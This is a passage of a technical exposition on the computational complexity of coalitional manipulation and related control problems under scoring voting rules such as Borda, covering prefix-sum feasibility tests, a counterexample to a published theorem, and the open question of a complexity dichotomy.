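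For example, under six-candidate Borda, two ballots cannot produce the totals (7, 7, 7, 3, 3, 3), but four ballots can produce (14, 14, 14, 6, 6, 6). The candidates with 14 points receive 5+5+4+0, 5+5+2+2 and 4+4+4+2, and those with 6 receive 3+3+0+0, 3+2+1+0 and 3+1+1+1. Four ballots of half weight would therefore give the original totals. The fractional grids that Li and colleagues studied are more restrictive, because every part of a candidate must reach the same total, whereas in the permutahedron only the average has to be right.

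### Vectors with two score levels

For a vector of k ones followed by m − k zeros, every whole-number list that passes the test is feasible. With t = 1, the test requires each total to be at most n. Comparing t = m − 1 with t = m shows that no total is negative. The totals therefore lie between 0 and n and sum to nk, which is enough to construct the ballots.

We list each candidate's name once for every point the candidate needs, keeping copies of the same name together. We then assign the nk names in the list, in order, to ballots 1 through n, returning to ballot 1 after ballot n. Each ballot receives k names, which go into the places worth a point. No ballot receives the same name twice, because the copies of a name fill at most n consecutive positions in the list, and names on the same ballot come from positions at least n apart.

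For example, suppose three ballots must give candidates a, b, c and d totals of 3, 2, 1 and 0 under 2-approval. Listing each candidate once per point gives the row a, a, a, b, b, c. The first two ballots approve a and b, and the third approves a and c.

Every other vector with two score levels is a rescaled and shifted version of one of these, whatever the gap between its levels, so the test is also exact for it once the totals are converted.

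### One Borda ballot is a tournament without cycles

A Borda ballot gives each candidate one point for every candidate ranked below it. A candidate's points therefore equal its number of wins in a round-robin tournament where each pair meets once and the higher-ranked candidate wins. Other round-robin tournaments can contain cycles, such as a beating b, b beating c and c beating a. The score list is then (1, 1, 1), which no ranking produces.

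H. G. Landau found in 1953 which score lists are possible. *The geometry of random tournaments* (Kolesnik and Sanchez, 2020) states his theorem: a list of m whole numbers is the score list of some round-robin tournament if and only if it sums to m(m − 1)/2 and every k players have at least k(k − 1)/2 wins between them. The condition is necessary because k players play k(k − 1)/2 matches among themselves, and one of them wins each match.

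If the prefix-sum test for a single Borda ballot is applied to the smallest totals instead of the largest, it becomes the test for whether a list of whole numbers is the score list of a round-robin tournament. A single ballot can produce only the score lists of tournaments without cycles. *Random walks on Coxeter interchange graphs* (Buckland, Kolesnik and colleagues, 2024) describes the rankings as the corners of the permutahedron and the score lists as all of its whole-number points.

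OEIS's *Number of forests of trees on n labeled nodes* gives the number of these points, which happens to equal the number of ways to connect m labelled points into a network without loops:

| Candidates | Whole-number lists that pass | Rankings | Share that are rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 86% |
| 4 | 38 | 24 | 63% |
| 5 | 291 | 120 | 41% |
| 6 | 2,932 | 720 | 25% |
| 10 | 205,608,536 | 3,628,800 | 1.8% |

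With five or more candidates, most lists that pass the prefix-sum test are not rankings. This is not a problem with a single ballot, because one can check whether the totals are a rearrangement of the scoring vector.

With n ballots, each pair of candidates meets n times. Kolesnik and Sanchez note that their proofs also cover tournaments with repeated matches, so a whole-number list passes the test for n Borda ballots exactly when n round-robin tournaments can produce it. A coalition needs n tournaments without cycles. These can exist even when an obvious solution uses cycles. For example, two cyclic tournaments give (2, 2, 2), but so do a ballot and its reverse.

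The list (7, 7, 7, 3, 3, 3) has no such alternative. Six players form a strong group of three and a weak group of three. In both tournaments, the matches within each group form a cycle, so every player wins once within its group. In the first tournament, the strong players win all nine matches against the weak ones, which gives (4, 4, 4, 1, 1, 1). In the second, each weak player beats a different strong player and loses to the other two, which gives (3, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2). These scores add up to (7, 7, 7, 3, 3, 3), but no two rankings produce that sum.

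### The theorem of Guo and colleagues

Guo and colleagues use this geometry to study committee elections, in which the candidates with the highest totals win a fixed number of seats. They ask how many of the current winners a coalition can force out, and call this the maximum displacement problem. They show that, to replace j winners, the coalition can concentrate on the j strongest outsiders and the j weakest winners. Each of its ballots ranks these outsiders in the top j places and these winners in the bottom j. The coalition succeeds if, for some cutoff B, these outsiders all finish with at least B points and these winners all with at most B − 1.

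This separates the problem into two questions: whether the top scores can lift every outsider far enough, and whether the bottom scores can keep every winner low enough. Both depend on which totals a set of ballots can produce. Guo and colleagues first prove that prefix sums describe the convex hull of these totals for any scoring vector. As they rightly note, this follows from classical results, including Rado's.

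Their Theorem 4 covers evenly spaced scores L, L + g, L + 2g and so on, where several places may share a score. It states that, for n ballots with the same vector, a whole-number list of totals is feasible if and only if it passes the prefix-sum test and every total leaves the same remainder as nL when divided by g. For (6, 3, 0), every total must therefore be a multiple of 3. For Borda, g = 1, so the remainder condition always holds and every whole-number point in the convex hull is feasible (Corollary 4).

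Both conditions are necessary, but they are not sufficient together. For one ballot with the vector (2, 1, 0), the list (1, 1, 1) is a whole-number point in the hull, but no ranking produces it. For (6, 3, 0), the list (3, 3, 3) is in the hull and has the right remainders, but again no ranking produces it.

### A counterexample with seven candidates

The theorem also fails in a complete election with two manipulators. Suppose that seven candidates compete under Borda, with the vector (6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0), and that three honest voters submit these ballots:

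- b1 > a2 > b3 > a3 > b2 > p > a1
- b2 > a3 > b1 > a1 > b3 > p > a2
- b3 > a1 > b2 > a2 > b1 > p > a3

Each b candidate has 12 points, each a candidate has 8 and p has 3. Two manipulators who rank p first raise p to 15. This leaves an allowance of 3 for each b candidate and 7 for each a candidate, the same allowances as in the earlier seven-candidate example of the supply obstacle. They pass the prefix-sum test:

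| t | Sum of the t largest allowances | Most that two ballots can give t rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 10 |
| 2 | 14 | 18 |
| 3 | 21 | 24 |
| 4 | 24 | 28 |
| 5 | 27 | 30 |
| 6 | 30 | 30 |

But p cannot win, because the two ballots contain four scores of 4 or 5 and, as before, only three rivals have room for one such score.

At best, the manipulators can make p lose by only one point. They can give the a candidates 5+2, 5+2 and 4+4, and the b candidates 3+0, 3+0 and 1+1, so that one a candidate finishes with 16 points and p with 15. A third manipulator would be enough, because p always wins when there are as many manipulators as honest voters.

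No smaller Borda election with two manipulators is a counterexample. An exhaustive check of the lists of totals for up to five rivals shows that every whole-number list that passes the test is feasible for two ballots.

The seven-candidate example refutes Theorem 4 without any assumption about P and NP. The theorem would also imply that P equals NP. Deciding whether p can win under Borda is NP-complete, but if the theorem were correct, manipulators could do it in polynomial time by sorting the allowances and checking the sums.

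Guo and colleagues know that Borda manipulation is hard in single-winner elections. They see no inconsistency, because making one particular candidate replace another is a different task from displacing as many winners as possible. The two tasks do differ, but Theorem 4 is about which totals ballots can produce, whatever the coalition's goal. In the example above, it applies directly to the six rivals and the scores 5 to 0.

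### Where the proof goes wrong

The error is in the step that turns totals into ballots. A Borda ballot for three candidates is the sum of two approval ballots. The first gives one point to each of the top two candidates, and the second gives another point to the top candidate. The two approval ballots must be nested, meaning that a candidate can receive the second point only if it also receives the first.

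Guo and colleagues cite a standard consequence of the Gale-Ryser theorem for the existence of nested layers. The theorem describes which row and column sums a table of zeros and ones can have. It guarantees layers of the right sizes whenever a list passes the prefix-sum test, but it does not guarantee that they are nested. For the totals (1, 1, 1), the first layer can give one point each to a and b, and the second can give one point to c. All three candidates then have the correct total, but the layers are not nested because c gets a point from the second layer and none from the first.

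This explains why the test works for vectors with two score levels, where each ballot has only one layer and so nothing to nest. For Borda, a list of whole numbers passes exactly when unnested layers can produce it. Cycles provide the same freedom in the tournament version.

### Why small experiments did not reveal the error

Guo and colleagues compared their method with exhaustive search on 1,200 random elections with up to seven candidates and two manipulators. The rules were Borda, Borda with all scores tripled, a truncated version of Borda, plurality and a rule that awards 3, 2 or 1 points. The two methods agreed on the maximum displacement every time.

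Such small elections hardly test the theorem. With seven candidates, a coalition can replace at most three winners, so each of the two questions involves at most three places per ballot. For two Borda ballots and three places, every whole-number list that passes the test is feasible. Replacing one or two winners involves at most two score levels, and the test is then exact for any number of ballots. Under Borda, the test can therefore fail within the tested range only when a single manipulator tries to replace three winners. The paper's illustration of Corollary 4 uses three candidates and three ballots with the vector (6, 5, 4), and the corollary is also true in that case.

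A failure is still possible within the tested range. Suppose six candidates compete under Borda for three seats, and three honest voters submit a > b > c > d > e > f, e > b > d > f > c > a and f > c > a > d > e > b. Then a, b and c win with 8 points each, while d, e and f have 7 each. A single manipulator wants to replace all three winners.

With the cutoff at 11, each outsider needs 4 more points, and the top three places are worth 5, 4 and 3. The prefix-sum test passes, because 4 ≤ 5, 8 ≤ 9 and 12 ≤ 12. Each current winner may receive up to 2 points, and the bottom three places are worth 2, 1 and 0. The method therefore reports that the manipulator can displace all three winners. But the outsider in third place reaches only 10 points, tying with the winner in fourth. The definition requires every outsider to finish strictly ahead, so the manipulator can displace only two.

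The failure depends on three outsiders having exactly the same score, which rarely happens in random elections. The agreement in 1,200 cases is therefore weak evidence for the theorem, particularly for larger elections.

The formula for keeping winners down has a separate mistake. For one ballot whose three lowest scores are 2, 1 and 0, it wrongly rules out allowances of 2, 1 and 0, which the ballot meets exactly. Replacing it with the condition on the j smallest allowances corrects the mistake. The method then gives a valid upper limit on how many winners a coalition can displace, because both tests are necessary conditions. The paper's listing shows only one version, from 23 January 2026, so the theorem and corollary have not been corrected there.

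### Uneven gaps and remainders

Guo and colleagues suggest that uneven spacing makes coalition problems hard. They argue that when step sizes vary, the feasible totals no longer share one remainder and may fall into several incompatible residue classes. A residue class is the set of whole numbers that leave the same remainder after division by a given number. They conjecture that the displacement problem can be solved in polynomial time while only a few ballots depart from the common step size, but becomes NP-hard once the number of such ballots reaches a small constant. They acknowledge that the hardness part is unproved.

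Under a single scoring rule, however, every voter uses the same vector, so step sizes can differ between ballots only when votes have different weights. For example, a Borda voter of weight 2 awards points in steps of 2, and one of weight 3 in steps of 3. The conjecture concerns mixtures of this kind, so it cannot explain why one scoring rule is harder than another when all votes count equally.

All candidates' totals fall in the same residue class, even when the gaps between scores in a vector are uneven. Let g be the largest whole number that divides every score gap. Each score then leaves the same remainder as αm when divided by g, so every total from n ballots leaves the same remainder as nαm. Guo and colleagues make the corresponding observation about ballots with different step sizes, and correctly add that some totals with the right remainder may still be unattainable. This arithmetic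 obstacle arises under (3, 1, 0), where g is 1 and remainders exclude nothing, but no candidate can receive 3n − 1 points.

Uneven gaps can therefore make the prefix-sum test less accurate, but they can also make feasible totals easier to recognise. With the vector (100, 10, 1, 0) and two ballots, a total of 110 must come from one first place and one second place, and 101 from one first place and one third, so the digits of the totals give the count matrix. A list is feasible exactly when no candidate's digits add up to more than 2 and the digits in each column add up to exactly 2. The list (110, 101, 11, 0) meets both conditions. The list (56, 56, 55, 55) passes the prefix-sum test but is infeasible, because each candidate's digits add up to more than 2.

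The same method works for any number of candidates if the scores continue as powers of ten and there are at most nine ballots. For two ballots under Borda, whose scores are evenly spaced, deciding whether an exact list of totals is feasible is the Permutation Sum problem, which is NP-complete. Although feasible totals are easy to recognise under the powers-of-ten rule, manipulating it may still be hard, because allowances let the manipulators choose among many lists of totals.

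## Rules with few score levels and the missing classification

When votes count equally, coalitional manipulation is in P for any fixed number of candidates m, so it is never hard for a single scoring vector. It can be hard only for a scoring rule with a vector for every m, and its complexity depends on how the vectors change as m grows.

### Linking the vectors

A classification needs some link between the vectors for different m. Without one, a rule could use Borda for 2, 4, 16, 65,536 candidates and so on, where each number is 2 raised to the power of the one before, and plurality for every other number of candidates. The usual hardness proof would have to fit a Permutation Sum instance into an election of one of the Borda sizes. For a list of 100,000 numbers, the next such size has almost 20,000 digits, and no polynomial-time procedure could write out an election that large. The complexity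 of this rule depends much more on the sequence of sizes than on the scores.

The usual remedy is to consider only pure scoring rules, which Betzler and Dorn introduced in 2010. Borda is pure because each new candidate adds a new highest score, k-approval because each adds a zero, and veto because each adds a one. A pure rule never loses a score level as candidates are added, so it cannot switch from Borda back to plurality.

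Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Schnoor (2014), in *A Control Dichotomy for Pure Scoring Rules*, examined which rules this definition includes. One of their examples is the Dowdall system, used to elect Nauru's parliament, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, ..., 1/m points. It is pure when written in fractions. Converting the scores to whole numbers requires multiplying them by a number that keeps growing with m, and then each vector no longer contains the previous one. They prove that some pure rules with fractional scores have no pure version in whole numbers. They also offer a more flexible definition, in which deleting one entry only has to leave a rescaled and shifted copy of the previous vector. Under that definition, whole numbers and fractions give the same set of rules.

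A classification also assumes, as before, that a computer can generate the vector for m candidates in time polynomial in m.

### The theorem on bounded levels

Hemaspaandra and Schnoor proved in 2016 that unweighted coalitional manipulation is in P for every scoring rule, pure or not, whose number of score levels is bounded by a constant. The theorem includes earlier results for k-approval and k-veto, which have two levels, and covers the Formula One points, which have at most 11 levels however many drivers compete.

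They explain the algorithm for vectors of the form (0, ..., 0, −β, −α), where α ≥ β ≥ 0. Adding α to every entry gives the usual form ending in zero, but the negative version is easier to follow. Each manipulator deducts α points from the candidate they rank last and β from the one they rank just above. A rival's surplus is its current lead over p, which is the negative of its allowance. The manipulators succeed if every rival loses at least its surplus.

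The obvious strategy of ranking the rival with the largest surplus last can fail. Let β = 2 and α = 3, and suppose that two manipulators face rivals a, b and c with surpluses of 4, 3 and 3. The manipulators deduct 10 points in total, which is exactly the sum of the surpluses, so they cannot waste any. Rival a must lose exactly 4 points, which is possible only as 2 + 2. Both manipulators must therefore rank a next to last, with b last on one ballot and c last on the other.

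If the first manipulator instead ranks a last and b next to last, the surpluses of a, b and c fall to 1, 1 and 3. The second manipulator can then deduct 3 points from c and 2 from either a or b, but the other still beats p by one point.

The algorithm of Hemaspaandra and Schnoor avoids this problem by keeping every option open. For each rival, let x be the number of manipulators who rank it next to last and y the number who rank it last. A pair (x, y) is acceptable if x + y ≤ n and βx + αy is at least the rival's surplus. In the example, the acceptable pairs are:

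- for a: (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2)
- for b and c: (0, 1), (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2)

The algorithm goes through the rivals in any order and records how many next-to-last and last places they could have used so far. It discards any combination that uses more than n of either.

| Rivals processed | Possible totals of (next-to-last places, last places) |
|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) |
| a | (2, 0), (1, 1), (0, 2) |
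| a, b | (2, 1), (1, 2), (2, 2) |
| a, b, c | (2, 2) |

The answer is yes exactly when the final row contains (n, n), which here is (2, 2). Working backwards shows how to reach it. Rival c must use (0, 1), because its only alternatives, (1, 0) and (0, 0), don't cover its surplus. This leaves (2, 1) for a and b, which they can reach only with (2, 0) and (0, 1). These choices give a count for every rival and place, and by the earlier argument with Hall's theorem, real ballots can produce any such counts.

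### How the table grows

This algorithm works like the earlier one that records combinations of leftover scores, but it treats places with the same score as identical. If the vector has c levels, each record needs only c − 1 counts, because the number of places used at the remaining level follows from the others. There are at most (nm)^(c−1) records, and at most (n + 1)^(c−1) ways to place each new rival. If c is a constant, the running time is polynomial, although its degree increases with c.

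The next table shows the largest possible number of records for 100 candidates and 10 manipulators who all rank p first.

| Rule | Score levels | Most records |
|---|---|---|
| 50-approval | 2 | 491 |
| (0, ..., 0, −β, −α), with α > β > 0 | 3 | 121 |
| 2 points for 34 places, 1 for 33 and 0 for 33 | 3 | 109,561 |
| Formula One | 11 | about 2.4 billion |
| Borda | 100 | about 10^102 |

The number of records also depends on how many places share each score, so one of the three-level rules needs fewer records than 50-approval. But the number of levels determines how fast the table can grow as the election gets larger.

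The size of the score gaps does not affect these bounds. The algorithm uses the scores only to check whether a rival's counts keep the rival within its allowance. Changing α from 3 to 1,000,003 changes which pairs pass this check but does not increase the number of pairs to consider.

Uneven gaps therefore do not make manipulation hard by themselves. Manipulation is in P for a rule that awards 1,000,000 points for first place, 1,000 for second, 7 for third and none for the rest, but it is NP-complete with two manipulators for Borda, whose gaps are all equal. The relevant difference between these rules is their number of score levels. Gaps could still matter for rules with an unlimited number of levels, which the theorem does not cover.

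### When ballots arrive as counts

The algorithm runs in polynomial time only because the input lists each manipulator separately, so n cannot exceed the length of the input. In what Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra call high-multiplicity representation, the input lists each distinct ballot once, with the number of voters who cast it, and gives n in binary. The size of the table can then be exponential in the length of the input. For example, a billion manipulators take only 30 binary digits, but the table for (0, ..., 0, −β, −α) could have 10^18 records.

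Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra look for a faster method by treating manipulation as a scheduling problem. Each rival is a machine whose deadline is the rival's allowance. Each positive score the manipulators give a rival is a job of that length. For the vector (4, 3, 3, 2, 0, ..., 0), there are 2n jobs of length 3 and n jobs of length 2. The manipulators succeed exactly when they can schedule all the jobs before the deadlines with at most n jobs on any machine.

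The limit of n jobs matters because no candidate can appear twice on a ballot. Suppose the vector is (2, 1, 1, 0) and one manipulator faces rivals with allowances of 2, 0 and 0. Both jobs of length 1 would fit on the first rival's machine, but the manipulator cannot rank the same rival both second and third.

Without this limit, scheduling is easy for any fixed set of job lengths, even when the number of jobs is enormous. For example, if the lengths are 2 and 3, one can group the jobs on each machine into blocks of length 6, each made of three 2s or two 3s, until at most two 2s and one 3 remain. These leftovers have a total length of at most 7. One can therefore reserve at most 12 units of time on each machine for the leftovers and any gap too short for another block, and fill the rest with blocks. Both kinds of block take the same time, so only the small reserved parts need a detailed search.

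The limit on jobs complicates this, because a block of three 2s uses up more of the limit than a block of two 3s. Suppose there are n jobs of each length, as under a rule that gives 3 points for second place, 2 for third and none below that. A machine with a deadline of at most 2n cannot exceed the limit, because every job has length at least 2. If three or more machines have later deadlines, the manipulators can put all the 2s on one of them and divide the 3s between two others. If only one or two machines have later deadlines, Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra use an integer program with a fixed number of unknowns.

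Their theorem covers every pure rule that gives fixed scores above the minimum to a fixed number of places and the minimum to all others. The Formula One points are an example. Rules with two score levels are also easy to manipulate. The theorem does not cover the rule that gives 2 points to the top third of the places, 1 to the middle third and 0 to the rest, although manipulation under that rule is in P when the input lists every manipulator.

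Large counts are thus much less of an obstacle than large weights. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra found no natural election problem that is in P when ballots are listed individually but not when the input gives them as counts. They constructed an artificial one, about adding candidates to an election in which the winners are the candidates with exactly half of all approvals.

### The conjecture that there is no dichotomy

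Hemaspaandra and Schnoor consider it extremely unlikely that manipulation is NP-complete for every rule with an unlimited number of score levels, as it is for Borda, because their algorithm takes quasipolynomial time when the number of levels grows slowly. Quasipolynomial time is at most 2^((log L)^d) for an input of length L and some constant d, which is more than polynomial but far less than exponential. The paper describes the condition as small scores that grow slowly, but the size of the algorithm's table depends only on the number of levels, so the time bound holds as long as that number is at most a fixed power of log m.

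If manipulation were NP-complete for such a rule, every problem in NP would have a quasipolynomial algorithm. Hemaspaandra and Schnoor therefore conjecture that manipulation has no dichotomy theorem for pure scoring rules, and that it has several different complexities between P and NP-complete under these rules. Control and bribery do have dichotomy theorems for pure scoring rules.

Later work on coalitions has mostly addressed questions other than how to classify scoring rules. For example, *New Approximations for Coalitional Manipulation in General Scoring Rules* (2017) gives an efficient way to find winning ballots when p can win by a large enough margin, and *New Complexity Results on Coalitional Manipulation of Borda* separates easy from hard cases within the Borda rule alone.

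We can still learn a good deal about the conjecture from truncated Borda, whose vector is (h, h−1, ..., 2, 1, 0, ..., 0). The number of positive scores, h, may depend on m. The rule is pure if h never falls as m grows and rises by at most 1 each time m increases by 1, because the new entry is then either another zero or a new highest score.

Some of these rules are in P even though h has no upper limit, so whether the number of levels is bounded does not separate the easy rules from the hard ones. The number of unknowns in Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra's integer program depends only on h, so its running time is at most g(h) times a polynomial in the input size, for some fast-growing function g. If h grows so slowly that g(h) never exceeds m, the running time is polynomial.

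At the other end, manipulation is NP-complete if h grows at least as fast as a fixed power of m, such as √m. One can prove this by adapting the Borda reduction of Davies and colleagues. The adapted reduction turns a Permutation Sum list of q numbers into an election with m chosen so that h = q + 2. The candidates are p, the extra rival d, one rival for each number, and m − h blockers with an allowance of zero. The blockers must fill all the zero-score places on both ballots, which leaves the scores 1 to q + 1 for d and the other rivals, exactly as in the Borda proof.

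The honest ballots need a different construction here. All m rotations of a ranking together give every candidate the same number of points. Swapping d with some candidate c in the rotation where d is first and c is second moves one point from d to c. Repeating this enough times produces any required scores, with d losing the points that the others gain.

The same reduction works when the number of zeros is fixed and h takes up all the other places. So if truncated Borda eventually adds only new highest scores, manipulation is NP-complete. If it eventually adds only zeros, the number of levels is bounded and manipulation is in P. If P ≠ NP, one can combine the two kinds of growth into a rule whose manipulation problem is neither in P nor NP-complete, using the method with which Richard Ladner showed in 1975 that NP contains such problems.

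The rule alternates between long stretches of each kind of growth, guided by a list of all polynomial-time algorithms and a list of all polynomial-time procedures that might reduce satisfiability to manipulation:

- While adding new highest scores, the rule waits until the next algorithm on the list gives a wrong answer for some election. An algorithm that never failed would solve an NP-complete problem in polynomial time.
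- While adding zeros, the rule waits until the next procedure on the other list fails to preserve the answer for some formula. A procedure that never failed would reduce satisfiability to a problem in P.

Each wait must end, because otherwise P would equal NP. Every algorithm on the first list therefore fails to solve manipulation under this rule, and every procedure on the second list fails as a reduction. The search for failures can advance much more slowly than m grows, so the vector can still be computed in polynomial time.

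Hence, if P ≠ NP, no dichotomy theorem can cover all pure scoring rules, as Hemaspaandra and Schnoor conjectured. The rule in this argument is artificial, however, because its scores depend on a search through algorithms. Hemaspaandra and colleagues use the same freedom in pure rules to show that some rules with only the scores 0 and 1 take longer to generate than others. A classification restricted to natural rules could still exist, so it matters whether a simply defined rule can also have intermediate complexity.

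### A natural candidate after the refuted hypothesis

In truncated Borda, h can be set to (log₂ m)^k, rounded down, for a constant k. For small m, h may need to rise more slowly to keep the rule pure. With k = 2, the rule has 100 positive scores for 1,024 candidates and 400 for about a million.

Hemaspaandra and Schnoor's algorithm takes quasipolynomial time for this rule, but that does not make it practical. With 1,024 candidates and two manipulators, it may need 3^99 (about 10^47) records, compared with about 10^487 for ordinary Borda.

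Under this rule, a list of q numbers becomes an election with about 2^(q^(1/k)) candidates. With k = 2, for example, a list of 98 numbers becomes an election with 1,024 candidates, of whom 924 are blockers. A polynomial-time algorithm for manipulation would therefore solve Permutation Sum in time 2^O(q^(1/k)). Since Permutation Sum is NP-complete, some reduction turns a 3-SAT formula of size s into a list of at most about s^b numbers, for a fixed b. Together, the reduction and the algorithm would solve 3-SAT in time 2^O(s^(b/k)), where the exponent grows more slowly than s if k is larger than b.

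Concluding that the rule lies between P and NP-complete requires an assumption that excludes such fast algorithms for 3-SAT. For more than 25 years, the standard assumption was the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cv) time on formulas with v variables. OpenAI's algorithm of October 2026 refuted ETH. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also refuted it, with a second algorithm that an internal Claude model found independently.

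The new algorithms are far from quasipolynomial. According to Computational Complexity, OpenAI's algorithm takes time 2^O(v log log v / √log v) times a polynomial, where v is the number of variables. Apart from the constant hidden in the O, the exponent is v times log log v / √log v, and this factor is still one half when v = 2^256. In a quasipolynomial algorithm, the exponent is only a power of log v. If that power is 2, the exponent is about 400 for a million variables.

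Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, propose replacing ETH with the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt put forward in 1990. It holds that for every ε > 0, no algorithm running in time 2^(L^(1−ε)) decides whether a formula of length L is satisfiable. The new algorithms do not contradict it, because √log v grows more slowly than any fixed power of v. Brunner and colleagues show that many lower bounds based on ETH remain valid under it, with a slightly smaller exponent. Their general theorem also allows reductions that take more than polynomial time, up to 2^(s^a) for some a < 1.

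The reduction to truncated Borda satisfies that condition when k > b. Under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, manipulation with h ≈ (log m)^k is therefore not in P. It is not NP-complete either, since a quasipolynomial algorithm for an NP-complete problem would solve 3-SAT in quasipolynomial time. So the refutation of ETH removes the usual justification for the conclusion, but the conclusion still follows from the Satisfiability Hypothesis. The argument does not determine how large k must be, because that depends on how efficiently one can reduce 3-SAT to Permutation Sum.

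Even if the Satisfiability Hypothesis also turned out to be false, a weaker version would be enough. Brunner and colleagues suggest assuming only that satisfiability requires more than 2^(L^δ) time for some fixed δ > 0, however small. One can then repeat the argument with k larger than b/δ.

Even without assuming ETH, a manipulation problem with a quasipolynomial algorithm is unlikely to be NP-complete. If it were, every problem in NP would have a quasipolynomial algorithm, and EXP would equal NEXP. EXP contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in time 2^(L^d) on inputs of length L, for some constant d, and NEXP contains those for which a computer can check a proof of "yes" in that time. If we pad the inputs of a NEXP problem with blanks to length 2^(L^d), checking a proof takes time polynomial in the padded length, so the padded problem is in NP. A quasipolynomial algorithm for it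 would take time 2^((L^d)^e) for some constant e, which is still exponential in L, so the original problem would be in EXP. Most complexity theorists expect EXP and NEXP to differ, but nobody has proved it.

The new algorithms also do not speed up manipulation of ordinary Borda. A formula that encodes each rival's place on the manipulators' ballots in binary needs at least about m log m variables. With that many variables, OpenAI's algorithm has a bound of roughly 2^(m √log m log log m), which is larger than the 3^(m−1) records that suffice for two manipulators. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes the same obstacle for graph problems whose solutions must be connected. A natural encoding of connectivity for a graph with n vertices also takes about n log n variables, so the refutation of ETH gives no subexponential algorithm for those problems.

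## Related problems that have been fully classified

When all votes count equally, dichotomy theorems cover every pure scoring rule for four problems closely related to manipulation: completing partial ballots, adding voters, deleting voters and bribing voters. The question in each is whether a given candidate can win when someone may complete or change part of the election. The theorems hold for scoring vectors with any number of distinct scores and any gaps between them, so these features alone cannot be the reason manipulation has no such theorem.

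### Possible winners

In the possible winner problem, each ballot is a partial order, which ranks some pairs of candidates and leaves the others open. The question is whether all the ballots can be completed so that p wins. Baumeister and Rothe (2012), in *Taking the Final Step to a Full Dichotomy*, give the example of a committee choosing a meeting date. If some members vote and leave before the others propose further dates, the early ballots don't rank the new dates.

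The Possible Winner problem is solvable in polynomial time for plurality and veto and NP-complete for every other pure scoring rule, apart from the trivial one under which all candidates always tie. Betzler and Dorn (2009), in *Towards a Dichotomy for the Possible Winner Problem in Elections*, proved this for every scoring vector except (2, 1, ..., 1, 0), and Baumeister and Rothe proved NP-completeness for that vector. The classification is the same if the chosen candidate must be the only winner.

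For plurality, the algorithm puts p first on every ballot that allows it, which fixes p's score. Each remaining ballot needs another candidate in first place, and no candidate may be first more often than p. Standard network-flow algorithms solve this assignment problem. For veto, the algorithm assigns last places in the same way.

Manipulation is the special case of the possible winner problem in which n ballots are blank and the others are complete. An algorithm for possible winners therefore also solves manipulation, and a hardness proof for manipulation also applies to possible winners. A hardness proof for possible winners need not apply to manipulation, because it can use partial orders that never occur in manipulation. Under 2-approval, for example, finding possible winners is NP-complete but manipulation is in P. Baumeister and Rothe point out that their theorem on possible winners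 has no direct consequence for manipulation, and propose a dichotomy for manipulation as future work.

### How the proofs handle uneven gaps

A vector with x(x + 1) entries either has at least x score levels or gives the same score to more than x places. Betzler and Dorn treat these two cases separately.

When there are many levels, the reduction is from Exact Cover by 3-Sets, the problem of deciding whether some of the three-element sets in a list together contain every element exactly once. The basic construction, which Xia and Conitzer had used for vectors with a stretch of equal gaps, has one partial ballot for each set {a, b, c}. The ballot ranks x > a > b > c above the remaining candidates but leaves open where a further candidate w goes among these four. Moving w from first place to fifth raises x, a, b and c by one place each.

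The election's complete ballots set the allowances. With 12 elements, these force w into fifth place on exactly four of the partial ballots and into first place on the rest. Each element can rise only once. Those four ballots produce 12 rises, so the four corresponding sets must contain every element exactly once.

This requires a rise to be worth the same number of points on every ballot, which fails when the gaps are uneven. If the vector starts with 20, 12, 7, 3, 1, the rises of a, b and c are worth 5, 4 and 2 points, and an element may be in a different position on the ballot for another set. Betzler and Dorn therefore use three ballots for each set, with the elements in the orders a > b > c, b > c > a and c > a > b. If w moves down on all three, every element gains 5 + 4 + 2 = 11 points. Extra candidates ensure that w moves down on all three ballots or on none of them. The proof therefore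 covers every such vector, even when the gaps are uneven.

The proofs for the other vectors of the form (α1, α2, ..., α2, 0) rely on the difference between the two gaps, so they don't cover (2, 1, ..., 1, 0), where the gaps are equal. For example, under (3, 2, ..., 2, 0) with N partial ballots, a candidate d may be allowed at most 2N − 1 points from those ballots. If d were in a middle place on every ballot, it would get 2N points, one too many. So d must be last at least once, and one last place lets it take one first place. The proof links such forced moves into a chain.

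Under (2, 1, ..., 1, 0), the corresponding allowance is N, which d can meet by taking a middle place on every ballot. Nothing forces d into last place, so the chain of forced placements no longer works. Baumeister and Rothe use a weaker condition that still holds: d must take a last place for every first place it takes. They reduce from Hitting Set, which asks whether some k elements include at least one member of every set on a list. Each set has a ballot on which a candidate representing one of its members must come first. If an element is not among the chosen k, a chain of other ballots forces each of its candidates to use up its only permitted first place, so none of them can come first on a set's ballot.

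### Adding, deleting and bribing voters

The other three problems start from complete ballots and a limit k:

- **Control by adding voters:** the person running the election may add up to k ballots from a given list of unregistered voters.
- **Control by deleting voters:** the same person may remove up to k ballots.
- **Bribery:** somebody may replace up to k ballots with any others.

Hemaspaandra and colleagues classified the first problem, and Hemaspaandra and Schnoor classified the other two. The table, in which α ≥ β ≥ 0, lists all the pure scoring rules for which the problems are in P. Rescaling or shifting a vector, or changing it for finitely many numbers of candidates, does not affect the complexity. The problems are NP-complete for all other pure rules.

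| Adding voters is easy | Deleting voters and bribery are easy |
|---|---|
| (α, β, 0, ..., 0), including plurality and 2-approval | (0, ..., 0, −β, −α), including veto and 2-veto |
| 3-approval | 3-veto |
| Veto | Plurality |
| 2-veto | 2-approval |
| (2, 1, ..., 1, 0) | (2, 1, ..., 1, 0) |

The two rules in each row are duals, meaning that negating every entry of either vector and reversing the order gives the other, up to a constant added to every entry. For example, 3-approval becomes (0, ..., 0, −1, −1, −1), and adding 1 to every entry gives 3-veto. Deleting a ballot under one rule has the same effect on the scores as adding the reversed ballot under its dual, so an algorithm for adding voters also works for deleting voters under the dual rule.

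Hardness is more difficult to transfer from the adding problem to the deleting problem. A reduction for the adding problem can use the registered ballots to set the scores because they are permanent, but every ballot in the deleting problem can be removed, so the proof has to make some of them unattractive to delete.

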